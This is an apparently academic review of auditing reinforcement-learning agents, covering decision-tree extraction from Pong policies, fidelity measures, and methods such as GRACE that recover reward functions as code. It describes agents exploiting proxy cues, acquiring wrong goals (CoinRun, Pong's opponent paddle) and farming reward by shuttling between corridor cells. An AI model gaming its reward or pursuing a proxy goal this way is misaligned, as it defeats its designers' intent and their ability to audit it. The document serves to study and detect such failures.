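*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Neuwirth and Riley, 2021) had reported much the same fault before Delfosse and colleagues described it as previously unknown. In Neuwirth and Riley's own version of Pong, agents trained against an opponent that always tracked the ball often won with the full 21 points. The same agents did no better than chance against a human, or against an opponent that moved randomly while the ball travelled away from it. Neuwirth and Riley suspected that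 the agents were using the opponent's paddle as an extra sign of where the ball was, so they trained an agent with a ball 6 pixels wide instead of 2. That agent played well enough to compete with a human.

Delfosse and colleagues repaired the SCoBot by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and training again. The new agent averaged 17.5 in the original game and could also play NoEnemy. The training reward was evidently enough for the agent to learn to play by following the ball once it could no longer use the opponent as an easier signal.

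### The tree describes one agent

Delfosse and colleagues extracted the tree from the SCoBot's selector, not from the deep agent. The deep agent failed NoEnemy in the same way, which suggests that it also depends on the opponent but does not show that it follows the same rule.

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, give a reason for caution. They trained agents with the same algorithm and the same reward but showed them the game in different formats. Every agent reached a perfect 21 in the original game:

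| What the agent sees | Lazy opponent | Hidden opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screen image | −4.4 | not reported |
| Objects only, background removed | 20.0 | 21.0 |
| White boxes in place of objects | 11.3 | 21.0 |
| Boxes shaded by type of object | 8.3 | 21.0 |
| A separate image for each type of object | 12.4 | 21.0 |
| List of object coordinates | −21.0 | −20.9 |

The agent that read coordinates, the format closest to a SCoBot's, depended completely on the opponent. The agent that saw screen images depended on it less, and the agent that saw the objects without the background hardly depended on it. Auditing a deep agent therefore requires a tree fitted to that agent's own actions.

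An extracted decision tree can mention only the quantities that its designers supply. The VIPER trees for Atari Pong came from a deep agent, but their inputs described only the ball and the agent's own paddle. If the deep agent had been following the opponent's paddle, the trees could not have shown it. They could still have reached a perfect score, because the ball's height predicts the height of the opponent's paddle almost exactly.

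### Wrong goal or wrong cue?

Delfosse and colleagues use "goal misalignment" to mean goal misgeneralization, and they compare Pong with CoinRun, where agents ran past the coin. But the SCoBot's behaviour fits two explanations. The agent may aim to return the ball and use the opponent's paddle to judge where the ball is, or it may aim to line up with the opponent's paddle and return the ball as a side effect.

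The tree does not separate them, because "if the opponent's paddle is lower, move down" is the right rule on either account. The modified games do not separate them either:

| Situation | Cue account | Paddle-goal account |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | lines up with the opponent, returns the ball | lines up with the opponent, returns the ball |
| Hidden opponent | has lost its sign of the ball, misses | has nothing to line up with, misses |
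| Lazy opponent | goes to where the opponent stopped, misses | goes to where the opponent stopped, misses |

CoinRun is better evidence of a wrong goal than Pong, because the CoinRun agent still ran and jumped skilfully and ended up in a particular place. A Pong score near −21 shows only that the agent missed the ball. The agent may have been skilfully tracking a motionless paddle or may have had no skill at all, and distinguishing the two would require a record of its paddle movements.

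The repairs do not settle the matter, because each produced a new agent whose goal may differ from the old one's. Deleting the opponent changed the agent's information but not its reward. Delfosse and colleagues also tried keeping the information the same and adding a reward for holding the paddle level with the ball. Agents trained either way did not rely on the opponent.

A better test would start with an agent that has been shown to return the ball without seeing the opponent. The experimenter would then show the opponent, keep it away from the ball and record where the agent moves its paddle. An agent that left a ball it could have returned in order to line up with the opponent would resemble the CoinRun agent. The agents that saw boxes shaded by type come close to this setup. They scored 21 with the opponent hidden but only 8.3 with a lazy opponent in view, apparently because the visible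 paddle drew them away from the ball some of the time. However, an agent whose goal was to return the ball might do the same if it were weighing two conflicting cues to the ball's position.

Looking inside the network could help resolve this. The cue account implies that the selector computes something like an estimate of the ball's height, partly from the opponent's paddle. An experimenter could search the 128 hidden units for such an estimate and overwrite it, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese location in their maze network. If the agent's paddle moved to the false height while the ball and the opponent's paddle stayed where they were, that would support the cue account.

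If the selector used only the distance between the paddles, no test of its actions could decide between the two accounts, because both would predict the same action for every input. One account combines a reward for returning the ball with a planner that misjudges where the ball is. The other combines a reward for lining up the paddles with a planner that makes no mistakes. Both would produce the same policy, so a program of that policy is not evidence for one over the other.

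The evidence therefore supports a weaker description that Delfosse and colleagues also use, shortcut learning, which means that the agent relied on a signal that worked only in training. An auditor who knows this can predict that the agent will fail against an opponent that doesn't track the ball. The auditor would need to know the agent's goal to predict what it would do if lining up and returning the ball stopped coinciding in some new way.

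### A perfect copy that nobody can read

All of this assumes that the tree matches the selector. Fidelity measures how closely they match, and a program can have either fidelity or readability without the other.

A policy network built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, can always be extracted with perfect fidelity. Çağlar Aytekin showed in 2022 that such a network is equivalent to a decision tree, a result that Delfosse and colleagues cite in support of using trees. The tree first branches on whether each unit in the first layer is on or off. Within each resulting branch, the input to each second-layer unit is a fixed linear formula in the original inputs, so the tree can branch on those units as well. At a leaf, the state of every unit is known, so each action's score is a linear formula in the original inputs, and the tree takes the action with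 the highest score.

Consider an invented network with one input, d, the height of the agent's paddle above the opponent's. Unit A outputs max(0, d − 2) and unit B outputs max(0, −d − 2). The score for DOWN is A, the score for UP is B, and the score for STAY is always 0.5. The exact tree is:

```
if d > 2:                        # A on, B off
    DOWN if d - 2 > 0.5 else STAY
elif d < -2:                     # A off, B on
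    UP if -d - 2 > 0.5 else STAY
else:                            # both off
    STAY
```

This tree matches the network's output for every value of d, including values that never occur in play. It reduces to moving towards the opponent's height whenever the gap exceeds 2.5.

The SCoBot selector's 128 hidden units have 2¹²⁸ combinations of on and off, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Many cannot occur, just as A and B cannot both be on, but the rest would be far too many to read, and each test could involve every input. VIPER's tree is small because it only approximates the network, so Aytekin's result does not guarantee its accuracy. The game scores that Delfosse and colleagues report for their trees do not measure fidelity either, since two policies can win equally often with different moves.

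### How to measure readability

Researchers often assume a tree is readable because it is a tree, or judge its readability by counting its nodes. In their 2025 study of distilled policies, Kohler and colleagues looked for a measure that would work across different kinds of program. They started from simulatability, which is how easily a person could work through a policy by hand. This can mean computing a single action or reading the whole policy, and the two can differ greatly. A balanced tree with 1,023 tests needs only ten comparisons to choose an action, but someone who wants to know everything it might do has to read all 1,023.

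The team used the time a computer needs to choose one action as a proxy for the effort of computing it by hand, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading it all. They first "unfolded" every policy, rewriting it as plain Python in which each multiplication and comparison appears separately. Without this step, policies of very different sizes got nearly the same measurements, because a single library call can hide thousands of operations.

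Trees were more readable than small neural networks when the team measured readability by time, but when it used size, a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The type of program that best balanced readability and reward also varied by task. It was a small network in a moon-landing task and a tree in Pong. None of the small policies reached the target score in Seaquest, an Atari game whose state takes 180 numbers to describe.

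These measures are easy to compute and repeat, and they broadly agree with earlier user studies. But they estimate a reader's effort rather than the reader's understanding, so a short program with unhelpful variable names would score well on both measures. The study also compares readability with reward rather than with fidelity, so an auditor cannot learn from it how much less accurate a more readable description of the agent would be.

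### INTERPRETER: short programs that people can edit

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from an overlapping team, introduced INTERPRETER, a method designed from the start to produce short programs. It fits trees in a loop like VIPER's and prints the best one as Python. Its trees can test the difference between two inputs, such as `Player.y - Ball.y`, where an ordinary tree would need many separate tests to approximate it. INTERPRETER also discards inputs that never change.

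With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat their neural oracles on six of eight Atari games and came close on the other two. Trees without the difference tests fell far short of the oracles at every size. On the simulated robots, the programs matched the oracle on HalfCheetah and Swimmer but could not control Walker2d or Hopper. On some tasks, including Pong, a program with only 16 nodes scored higher than its oracle, so it must sometimes have acted differently from the oracle.

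The team asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate four Pong policies, each from a different method: a Python program from INTERPRETER, a set of polynomial equations, a SCoBot rule list, and a policy in first-order logic. Participants rated whether they could see which inputs mattered, follow how the policy used them, check that it acted for the right reasons, and correct it if necessary. INTERPRETER received the highest ratings. However, the team told participants that they did not have to read the policies carefully, and asked for opinions rather than setting tasks. The ratings therefore show which format people liked, but not whether a reader would notice that a policy was following the wrong paddle.

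In Seaquest, a submarine is supposed to rescue divers, but the game rewards shooting enemies and not picking up divers. Kohler and colleagues added one line at the top of a 32-node program to make the submarine go up when a diver is on board. The share of games in which it rescued at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. Unlike in Pong, the original behaviour was what the training reward encouraged. The program made that behaviour easy to change, but a reader needed the game's manual to know it was wrong.

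Their Pong program is especially useful here, because it comes from another agent trained on object coordinates and gives a different picture from the SCoBot's tree. Most of its tests concern the ball, and only one of the six involves the opponent. That test applies when the ball is roughly in the opponent's half and the agent's paddle is not far above it:

```
if Enemy.y <= 0.25:    # opponent is high (y increases downwards)
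    move down
else:
    move up
```

This program moves away from the opponent's height, so lining up with the opponent cannot be its goal. Kohler and colleagues replaced `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y`. The program then played the original game as well as before and no longer lost performance against the lazy opponent. It had been using the opponent's position as a proxy for the ball's, as the cue account would predict. The result does not carry over to the SCoBot, which is a different agent with a different tree. The edit also did not repair the neural oracle.

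### Agreement in familiar states

Fidelity always refers to a particular set of states. If p(s) is the share of state s in that set,

fidelity = Σ p(s) · [1 if the program and the agent choose the same action in s, otherwise 0]

States with p(s) = 0 don't affect fidelity, so a program can have a fidelity of 100% and still disagree with the agent in all of them. In states from ordinary Pong, the ball and the opponent are nearly always at the same height, so a program that follows the ball and one that follows the opponent choose almost the same actions. Both can closely match an agent that follows either.

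A simple bound shows how far a measurement carries over to new conditions:

fidelity in new conditions ≥ fidelity in old conditions − ½ Σ |p_new(s) − p_old(s)|

The subtracted term measures how much the two sets of states differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they share no states. Suppose a program agrees with the agent in 98% of familiar states, and the new conditions differ by 0.6. The program is then guaranteed to agree with the agent in only 38% of states under the new conditions. True fidelity may be much higher, but the original measurement doesn't show that it is.

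An extracted program can have a perfect fidelity score and still give a reader the wrong idea of how the agent decides. Kohler and colleagues ran INTERPRETER on a human expert's policy for fertilising maize in a crop simulator, and the program reproduced the expert's actions with 100% accuracy. The expert's policy was to apply set amounts 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The program instead compares nitrogen with the number of days since planting, the weight of the grain and the total mass of the plants. In the simulated seasons, these quantities evidently changed together closely enough to identify the right days. In a year when the maize grew slowly, the program might depart from the expert's schedule.

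VIPER and DAGGER sample states from the tree's own runs, but this does not solve the problem, because ordinary games of Pong never include an opponent that stops moving.

An auditor can query the trained network in any state, including invented ones, whereas a researcher who has only recordings of behaviour cannot. In Pong, the auditor can place the ball and the opponent at different heights and compare the network's action with the program's. The auditor can then report fidelity separately for ordinary and altered states, and refit the program if fidelity is low in the altered ones. This works only for alterations that somebody thinks to try, and in Pong the idea for which one to try came from the tree itself.

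## How a reward function is recovered as code from behaviour

A researcher who extracts a policy can compare the program with the agent one action at a time. Rewards allow no such direct check, because nobody can observe what an agent's behaviour is optimising. Researchers have to judge a candidate reward program by the behaviour it would lead to, and most methods do so in a loop:

1. Propose a reward program.
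2. Find or approximate how an agent would act if it optimised that reward.
3. Compare this with the observed behaviour.
4. Revise the program and start again.

The corridor agent shows why step 2 matters. Suppose an observer sees it walk from cell 1 to the coin in cell 10 and guesses `return 1 if agent_cell > 5 else 0`. The recorded run scores well under this guess, with a reward in each of its last five cells. But an agent that optimised this reward would never step onto the coin, because doing so ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, stepping from cell 9 onto the coin gives a return of 1.9, while walking back and forth between cells 8 and 9 forever gives 10.

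Step 2 also takes the most compute, since it can mean training a new agent for every candidate. Methods differ largely in how they avoid that training and in how much of the program a person writes beforehand.

### A person writes the program and leaves holes

Zhou and Li (2021), in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, have a person write the reward program but leave its numbers blank. Demonstrations then supply the numbers. One of their tasks is DoorKey, a small grid in which the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green tile. Their program for it looks at the latest event in the run and has five holes, h1 to h5:

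```
reach_goal:     h1
unlock_door:    h2
close_door:     h3, but 0 once the penalties for closing would outweigh h2
pick_up_key:    h4 before the door is unlocked, 0 afterwards
drop_key:       h5 before the door is unlocked, 0 afterwards
anything else:  0
```

The program can look back over the whole run, so the same action can earn different amounts at different times. (Reward machines, which are finite automata that pay reward according to the events so far, fit the same format.)

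If the reward for picking up the key were 0.5 and the penalty for dropping it only 0.2, an agent would gain 0.3 every time it did both, and it might never go near the door. The person therefore adds constraints, such as h4 + h5 ≤ 0, and a rule that the reward for reaching the goal must be at least as large as any other.

To infer the numbers, Zhou and Li need an assumption about the planner. Theirs is that runs become exponentially more likely as their total reward rises:

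p(τ | l) ∝ p(τ) · exp(l(τ))

Here τ is a run, l is a completed reward program, l(τ) is the total reward it gives the run, and p(τ) is how probable the dynamics alone make it. The search then works as a contest. A neural network f learns to tell the expert's runs from the agent's. For each step of a run, the probability it gives to "this is the expert" is

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + exp(l))

where f and l are the values that the network and the program give to that step. A good program is one that makes this judge fail:

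J(l) = average over the agent's runs of Σ log D + average over the expert's runs of Σ log(1 − D)

The first term is high when the judge misclassifies the agent as the expert, and the second is high when it misclassifies the expert as the agent. If f and l are equal at a step, D is ½, which means the judge rates the agent and the expert as equally likely.

Ordinary gradient methods cannot adjust a program full of if-statements, so a second network, the sampler q, proposes values for the holes from a Gaussian distribution. Training adjusts q to maximise

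H(q) + J_c(q) + average of J(l) over programs drawn from q

H(q) is the entropy of the sampler, which keeps it from converging too early, and J_c(q) is a penalty for breaking the person's constraints. In step 2 of the loop, the method trains only one agent, using the most probable program under q. It scores 16 sampled programs on that agent's runs, giving more weight to runs that the candidate program would have made more probable.

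With ten demonstrations of DoorKey, agents learned the task in fewer steps than with the environment's own reward, which is given only at the goal. GAIL and GAN-GCL, two methods that infer a neural network instead of a program, made almost no progress. A single demonstration worked as well as ten. The completed programs also trained agents in larger versions of each task, in one case going from a two-room maze to one with up to nine rooms.

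To see how much of this came from the demonstrations, Zhou and Li also tried filling the holes with random numbers that only had to satisfy the constraints. On a 16-by-16 DoorKey grid, agents trained with random numbers still learned faster than those trained with the environment's own reward, though agents trained with the inferred numbers learned fastest. Most of the benefit on this easy task therefore came from the person's list of events. On KeyCorridor, a harder task in which the agent searches several rooms for a key, random numbers worked worse than the environment's own reward and the inferred ones worked clearly better.

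That list is the weak point in an audit, because the inference can only assign reward values to events on it. If an auditor wrote a CoinRun program with a hole for "reach the coin" and none for "reach the end wall", the inference would probably return a large positive number for the coin, since the agent touched the coin at the end of every successful training run.

### GRACE: a language model writes the whole program

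In GRACE (Sapora et al.), a language model writes complete reward functions in Python, without a human sketch, and revises them in three phases.

The first phase starts from expert runs and runs by an agent acting at random. The language model reads some of the expert runs and writes an initial population of programs that should score expert states high and other states low. It can also mark which expert states complete the task. If it does, all other expert states are treated as negative examples, along with the random agent's states.

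The second phase is an evolutionary search. Each program r gets a fitness:

f(r) = average over expert states of log D(s) + average over negative states of log(1 − D(s))

D(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a|s))

D(s) is again the probability that the state came from the expert, and π(a|s) is the probability of the action taken there. Suppose π(a|s) is 0.5. A program that returns 3 for an expert state and −3 for a negative state has a fitness of log 0.976 + log 0.909, or about −0.12, while one that returns 0 for both has a fitness of about −1.50. The search picks programs to revise with probability proportional to exp(f), where f is the fitness, so fitter programs tend to be revised more often. The language model receives the chosen program's source code, a sample of states that the program scored badly and the values it returned for them, and writes a corrected version. The search keeps the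 fittest programs and repeats this process for up to 100 generations.

In the third phase, GRACE checks what behaviour a reward leads to. It trains an agent on the best program with PPO and adds the agent's runs to the negative examples. If the agent has collected reward without doing what the expert did, the states in those runs now count against the program, and the search resumes. In the corridor, the runs that shuttle between cells 8 and 9 would enter the data at this point.

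However, Sapora and colleagues fed such runs back only in their experiments on simulated robots, where they did so ten times. They found it unnecessary in the other two domains, so the search there had no information about how an agent would exploit a candidate reward. It only had to separate two fixed sets of states, which is a classification problem.

### Two recovered rewards, read closely

BabyAI is a family of grid puzzles with written instructions such as "go to the red ball". One reward program that GRACE produced for it runs to well over a hundred lines, most of which look things up in the grid. Its logic is short:

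```
target = the kind and colour of object named in the instruction
if the agent or every matching target is out of view:  return 0
if a matching target is in the cell the agent faces:   return 100
return 1 / (1 + distance to the nearest matching target)
```

An earlier version gave a reward of 100 when the agent stood within one cell of the target, and also when the target vanished from the grid, on the assumption that the agent had picked it up. The later version requires the agent to face the target.

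The last line gives slightly more reward as the agent gets closer, to guide it early in learning. The researchers prompted the language model to reward intermediate progress, and asked for more such hints when a reward trained agents poorly. On OpenTwoDoors, where agents had been getting stuck, these hints made training much faster. Because the hints are there to help training, they don't give an auditor evidence that the expert cared about distance.

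The program for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, is harder to read because its inputs are numbers without names. It contains this line:

```
reward += min(0, state[0]) * 2.0    # Bonus for negative feature 0
```

If feature 0 is negative, this adds a negative number, so the line is a penalty and the comment is wrong. Together with two other lines, it subtracts 2 points for each unit feature 0 is above zero and 2.5 for each unit below, so the best value is exactly zero. The program gives a positive reward only for a positive value of feature 5. In the standard Hopper task, feature 5 is forward speed, so rewarding it is sensible. Still, an auditor who trusted the comments would misunderstand the reward, though anyone can check them by running the code.

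### What GRACE achieved

Sapora and colleagues trained new agents on the recovered rewards and measured how often they succeeded at the real task. They compared these agents with others trained on the true reward or by GAIL, which used 2,000 demonstrations per level, while GRACE used eight. The table shows some of the BabyAI levels. The team created the last three so that they could not have been in the language model's training data.

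| BabyAI level | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBall | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| OpenTwoDoors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| OpenDoorLoc | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| PickupLoc | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| PlaceBetween (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| SortColors (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| OpenMatchingDoor (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

On OpenDoorLoc, the recovered reward did far better than the true one, presumably because the true reward is given only on success, while the recovered one also guides the agent towards success. A single program written to cover many levels reached 0.92, compared with 0.95 for the true reward.

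On the simulated robots of the MuJoCo suite, the scores are average returns. AIRL is another method that infers a neural reward, and both it and GAIL had 200 demonstrations here. The GRACE column is for programs written by the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B:

| Robot | True reward | GAIL | AIRL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,056 | 2,028 | 2,106 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 1,982 | 2,108 | 2,229 |
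| Ant | 6,239 | 5,521 | 4,308 | 6,085 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 6,521 | 6,512 | 5,921 |

The code rewards beat both neural methods on three robots and lost on Humanoid. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model handles poorly the long lists of numbers that describe Humanoid's state. They expect the same trouble when the goal depends on images, since it is hard to write "navigate to the cat" as code that reads pixels.

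The third domain was AndroidWorld, a simulated phone. The demonstrations were recordings of people using the Clock app, 12 for setting a timer and 8 for each of two stopwatch tasks. The reward program for the timer task gives 0.2 for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 more for typing the right digits in order, and 100 when the digits match the requested time. Sapora and colleagues report the trained agents' results as learning curves averaged over the three tasks, with no table of final scores.

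### A perfect ranking and a reward that trained agents badly

GRACE reached a fitness of 1.0 on every BabyAI level and on the Android data. The fitness formula cannot produce 1.0, because it adds two log probabilities and so never exceeds 0. The reported 1.0 means that the program gave every expert state a higher value than every negative state.

Separating the expert's states from the negative ones is a weaker result than it sounds, because its difficulty depends on which negative states are used. In OpenMatchingDoor, the agent has to open the door whose colour matches a key. A random agent rarely opens any door, so a program that rewarded opening any door could rank the states almost perfectly. On a phone, most of the negative examples came from other apps, such as the calculator, so a program that only recognised the Clock app would tell those apart from the expert's screens.

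OpenMatchingDoor is also the level where the recovered reward did worst relative to the true reward, with a success rate of 0.35 against 0.79. Sapora and colleagues do not say why, but there are at least three possible reasons. The program may have been wrong, for example by ignoring the key's colour. They report similar mistakes on other levels. Programs for OpenTwoDoors often ignored the order of the doors, and some for SortColors rewarded the agent for picking up and dropping both objects, wherever they landed. Or the program may have defined success correctly but included hints that led the agent into a dead end. A lack of hints would not explain the gap, because the true reward had none and still trained agents to 0.79. The difference may also be partly chance, as the BabyAI results have no error bars.

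If an agent trained on the recovered reward fails at the task, an experimenter could distinguish a wrong reward from a failure to learn by checking the agent's score on that reward. A nearly maximal score means the reward is wrong, while a low score means the agent failed to learn.

The new levels matter because the standard ones are public, and a language model may have seen the reward for "GoToRedBall" in its training data. On SortColors and PlaceBetween, even agents trained on the true reward achieved almost nothing, so those results cannot show whether the recovered reward was right. The recovered reward did not clearly succeed on OpenMatchingDoor, the only new level where a clear success was possible.

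### Whose goal did GRACE recover?

An auditor wants to find the unknown goal of a neural network, but these demonstrations were of known tasks. The BabyAI demonstrations came from BabyAI-Bot, a hand-written program designed to solve these puzzles optimally, so its goal was known and it had no unwanted behaviour for a reward program to reveal. The Android demonstrations came from people carrying out stated tasks. The robot demonstrations probably came from trained networks, as is usual on that benchmark, but these networks performed well on their training task, and the comparison was with that task's reward.

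It is reasonable to start with known goals because the researcher can check the answer against them. But the input also contained part of the goal. The BabyAI and timer programs both receive the instruction as text and extract the target from it. The language model used the demonstrations to work out how to tell that an instruction like "set a timer for 6 hours" had succeeded. An agent that has acquired the wrong goal comes with no such instruction, or with a misleading one.

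The choice of positive examples narrows the evidence further. In BabyAI, only the last state of each expert run counted as an expert state, because these episodes end on success, so what the bot did on the way there did not affect the fitness. If an agent had detoured to touch every blue box before finishing, the final state might look the same, in which case the reward program would not include boxes.

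In the corridor example, the method would receive final states in which the agent and the coin are both in cell 10. The coin reward and the cell-10 reward would both rank these states above all others. A language model would very likely write the coin reward, because its training text describes many games in which players collect coins. The coin reward is a good guess at what the designers intended, but it could easily be wrong about what the agent acquired, and the fitness score would not correct the error.

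The search itself could take a neural agent's runs as input as easily as a bot's. An auditor could use whole runs as positive examples, withhold the instruction, and include runs from altered environments.

### Scoring a goal by planning for it

Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) come closer to carrying out the whole loop in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, which aims to teach a robot arm a task from one to three demonstrations. A vision-language model proposes Python programs that describe the demonstrator's intent. Each program takes a scene and returns goals, ordered subgoals and constraints, which a planner can turn into motions. The program specifies a goal rather than a numerical reward, but it has the same role because it also needs a planner to produce behaviour.

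The method ranks the programs by Bayes' rule:

p(E | D) ∝ p(E) × product over demonstrations of p(τ | x₀, E)

E is the program, D the set of demonstrations, and x₀ the scene at the start of demonstration τ. To estimate the last factor, a planner computes how someone with the intention described by E might have acted, and assigns lower probability to ways that take more effort or are roundabout. The score also favours specific programs. Suppose all three demonstrations show utensils going into a pot in order of size. If the intention were only "put the utensils in the pot", that order would be a coincidence, so the program that requires the order scores higher. The vision-language model then uses the scores to generate better programs.

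This scoring raised the robot's success rate on new layouts and objects by 34 percentage points with one demonstration and 28 with three, compared with a vision-language model planning without it. The method depends on having a planner that resembles the demonstrator. Such a planner is plausible when the demonstrator is a person moving kitchen utensils, but nobody has an equally good model of how a neural network turns goals into actions.

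### Trees and formulas

A reward program can also be a decision tree, with a number at each leaf instead of an action. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, learned such trees from someone's preferences between pairs of runs. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, found the trees broadly competitive with neural networks on harder tasks. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the procedure's four stages, which are to estimate the total reward of each run from the preferences, assign rewards to the leaves, grow the tree by adding tests, and prune it. Each test uses a single feature because tests that combine many are much harder to read.

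Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, give a clear example of what a reader can learn from inspecting a recovered reward. In their version of cart-pole, the true reward was 1 whenever the pole was within 12 degrees of upright and the cart was within 2.4 units of the centre. They generated runs by random play, ranked pairs of them by the true reward, and fitted a decision tree with three tests to these rankings. In random play the pole falls long before the cart leaves the track, so the rankings held almost no information about the cart's position. The tree tested the pole's angle but had no clear test for the limits of the track.

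An agent trained on this tree scored the full 200 points from the usual starting position, so its behaviour there gave no sign of a fault. When it started at the edge of the track, it scored about 8, compared with 172 for an agent trained on the true reward. Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment. The fault was visible in the tree before any agent was trained on it. A neural reward learned from the same preferences also failed, but its fault came to light only after someone had trained an agent on it.

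The results on Atari games were less clear. In Breakout, the tree rewarded screens with missing bricks instead of the act of hitting one. In Beam Rider, it gave a low reward to the yellow flash that marks a destroyed enemy, apparently because losing a life causes a similar flash. Readers had to infer this from sample screens, and the agents trained best when the reward was a blend of all the leaves, which can't be traced to a few decisions.

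These trees describe the goals of the person, or the criteria of the rule, that supplied the preferences. They would be evidence about a trained agent only if the preferences came from the agent's behaviour, for instance from ranking its runs above random ones.

Another route is symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers. A researcher could first recover a neural reward from behaviour and then fit a formula to its outputs. The formula would be easier to read, but it would contain the neural reward's errors as well as its own approximation errors.

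Some readable reward programs are not inferred from observed behaviour. In *EvoNav* (2026), a language model evolves Python rewards for robot navigation in a search much like GRACE's, but the search keeps the programs that train the best robots. This produces a good training reward, but an auditor cannot use it to learn what any existing robot is pursuing.

### Rewards recovered from trained networks

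Researchers have begun to infer rewards from neural networks, mostly language models, though the results are rarely programs. In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues trained two small models, of 70 and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier's score as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward from the models' outputs. This is a proper test in one respect, because the agent is a trained network and the recovered reward can be compared with the one used in training.

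For each prompt, the reward was fitted to score a text from the trained model above one from the model before training. The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. Retraining the smaller model with its recovered reward cut the probability of toxic output from 12.4% to 6.2%, about as much as the original reward had.

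However, the team already knew to look for toxicity. The method trained on non-toxic examples from one side and toxic examples from the other, so the examples were already split by toxicity. An auditor who did not suspect toxicity would have no reason to sort them that way. The method also generated 60 rewards over 60 rounds of fitting, and eight of the good ones classified sentences about equally well but gave them very different scores.

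In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) respond to this ambiguity by recovering a probability distribution over rewards. They start with a broad distribution, narrow it with each batch of paired texts, and use the remaining uncertainty to flag prompts on which the reward cannot be trusted, a warning that a single reward would not give. But the distribution covers only rewards that are a weighted sum of the numbers in a text's embedding (a list of numbers a network uses to represent the text). More data will generally narrow the distribution even if the model's real objective has some other form.

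Both studies produce a list of weights on unnamed features. The list can score a new sentence, but a person can't read it to find out what the model favours. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) derives a reward with even less structure from the probabilities that a fine-tuned model gives to each word or word fragment, so the reward is little more than the policy in another notation. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests using psychology's formal models of how people infer each other's goals as a benchmark for recovered rewards.

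The most readable result from a neural agent is probably the set of object scores that Brown and Young fitted to each of their maze agents. There are 24 scores per agent, one for each combination of colour and shape, and they give the probability that it picks object A over object B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

Averaging the scores over all objects of one shape or colour shows what the agent responds to. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and crosses mattered most. Nobody had designed these preferences. Brown and Young also built a model that predicts the preferences from an agent's training history alone, by simulating how a few hidden values change during training.

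The scores are a table of numbers, though anyone could write them as a reward program of a few lines. The researchers decided in advance that the agent's goal would concern objects, much as Zhou and Li's human author decides which events can matter. They fitted the scores to choices in new mazes rather than to recordings from training.

None of these studies recovers a reward program from a neural agent whose goal was unknown. The CoinRun agents of Langosco and colleagues would be good subjects for a first attempt, because tests with displaced coins have already shown where they tend to go. A researcher could give GRACE such an agent's training runs, then add runs with the coin moved, and see when the program no longer refers to the coin.

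## Which reward programs the same behaviour leaves open

More than one reward program can almost always account for all of an agent's actions, partly because observers have to guess the planner. But even an observer who knows the planner and has the agent's complete policy, rather than a few recordings, cannot narrow the candidates down to one. Some of the remaining programs differ only in form, while others would lead the agent to act differently if the environment changed.

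### Two programs, one policy

Take a corridor with only three cells. The coin is in cell 3, reaching it ends the episode, and γ = 0.9. Two reward programs pay for moves as follows:

| Move | Coin program pays | Q-value | Second program pays | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEFT in cell 1 (into the wall) | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| RIGHT from cell 1 to cell 2 | 0 | 0.90 | 9 | 0.90 |
| LEFT from cell 2 to cell 1 | 0 | 0.81 | −10 | −9.19 |
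| RIGHT from cell 2 to the coin | 1 | 1.00 | −9 | −9.00 |

A planner that maximises the return goes straight to the coin under both programs. Under both, RIGHT gives a higher return than LEFT, by 0.09 in cell 1 and 0.19 in cell 2. Yet anyone reading the second program would think that the agent likes cell 2 and dislikes the coin.

The second program comes from the first by potential shaping:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

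The potential Φ assigns a number to each state, here 10 to cell 2 and 0 to the other two. Moving from cell 1 to cell 2 gives a reward of 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and taking the coin gives 1 + 0 − 10 = −9. For an agent that walks from cell 1 to the coin, the potential adds 9 to the first reward and subtracts 10 from the second. Discounting reduces that 10 to 9, so the two additions cancel. From any starting state s, the additions total −Φ(s) whatever route the agent takes, so they don't change which route is best.

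Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment, as long as the discount factor stays the same and the potential is zero wherever an episode ends. Programmers use it to give a learner hints without changing which behaviour is best. (The distance hints in GRACE's programs do not have this form, so they carry no such guarantee.)

### Differences that never matter, and differences that might

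Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the ambiguity into two kinds. They speak of representational unidentifiability when two reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible environment. For rewards that depend only on the state, they prove that this happens exactly when

R′ = αR + c

for some positive number α and some constant c. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states and rewards of (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) are the same incentives in different units, and an auditor has no reason to care which one a method returns.

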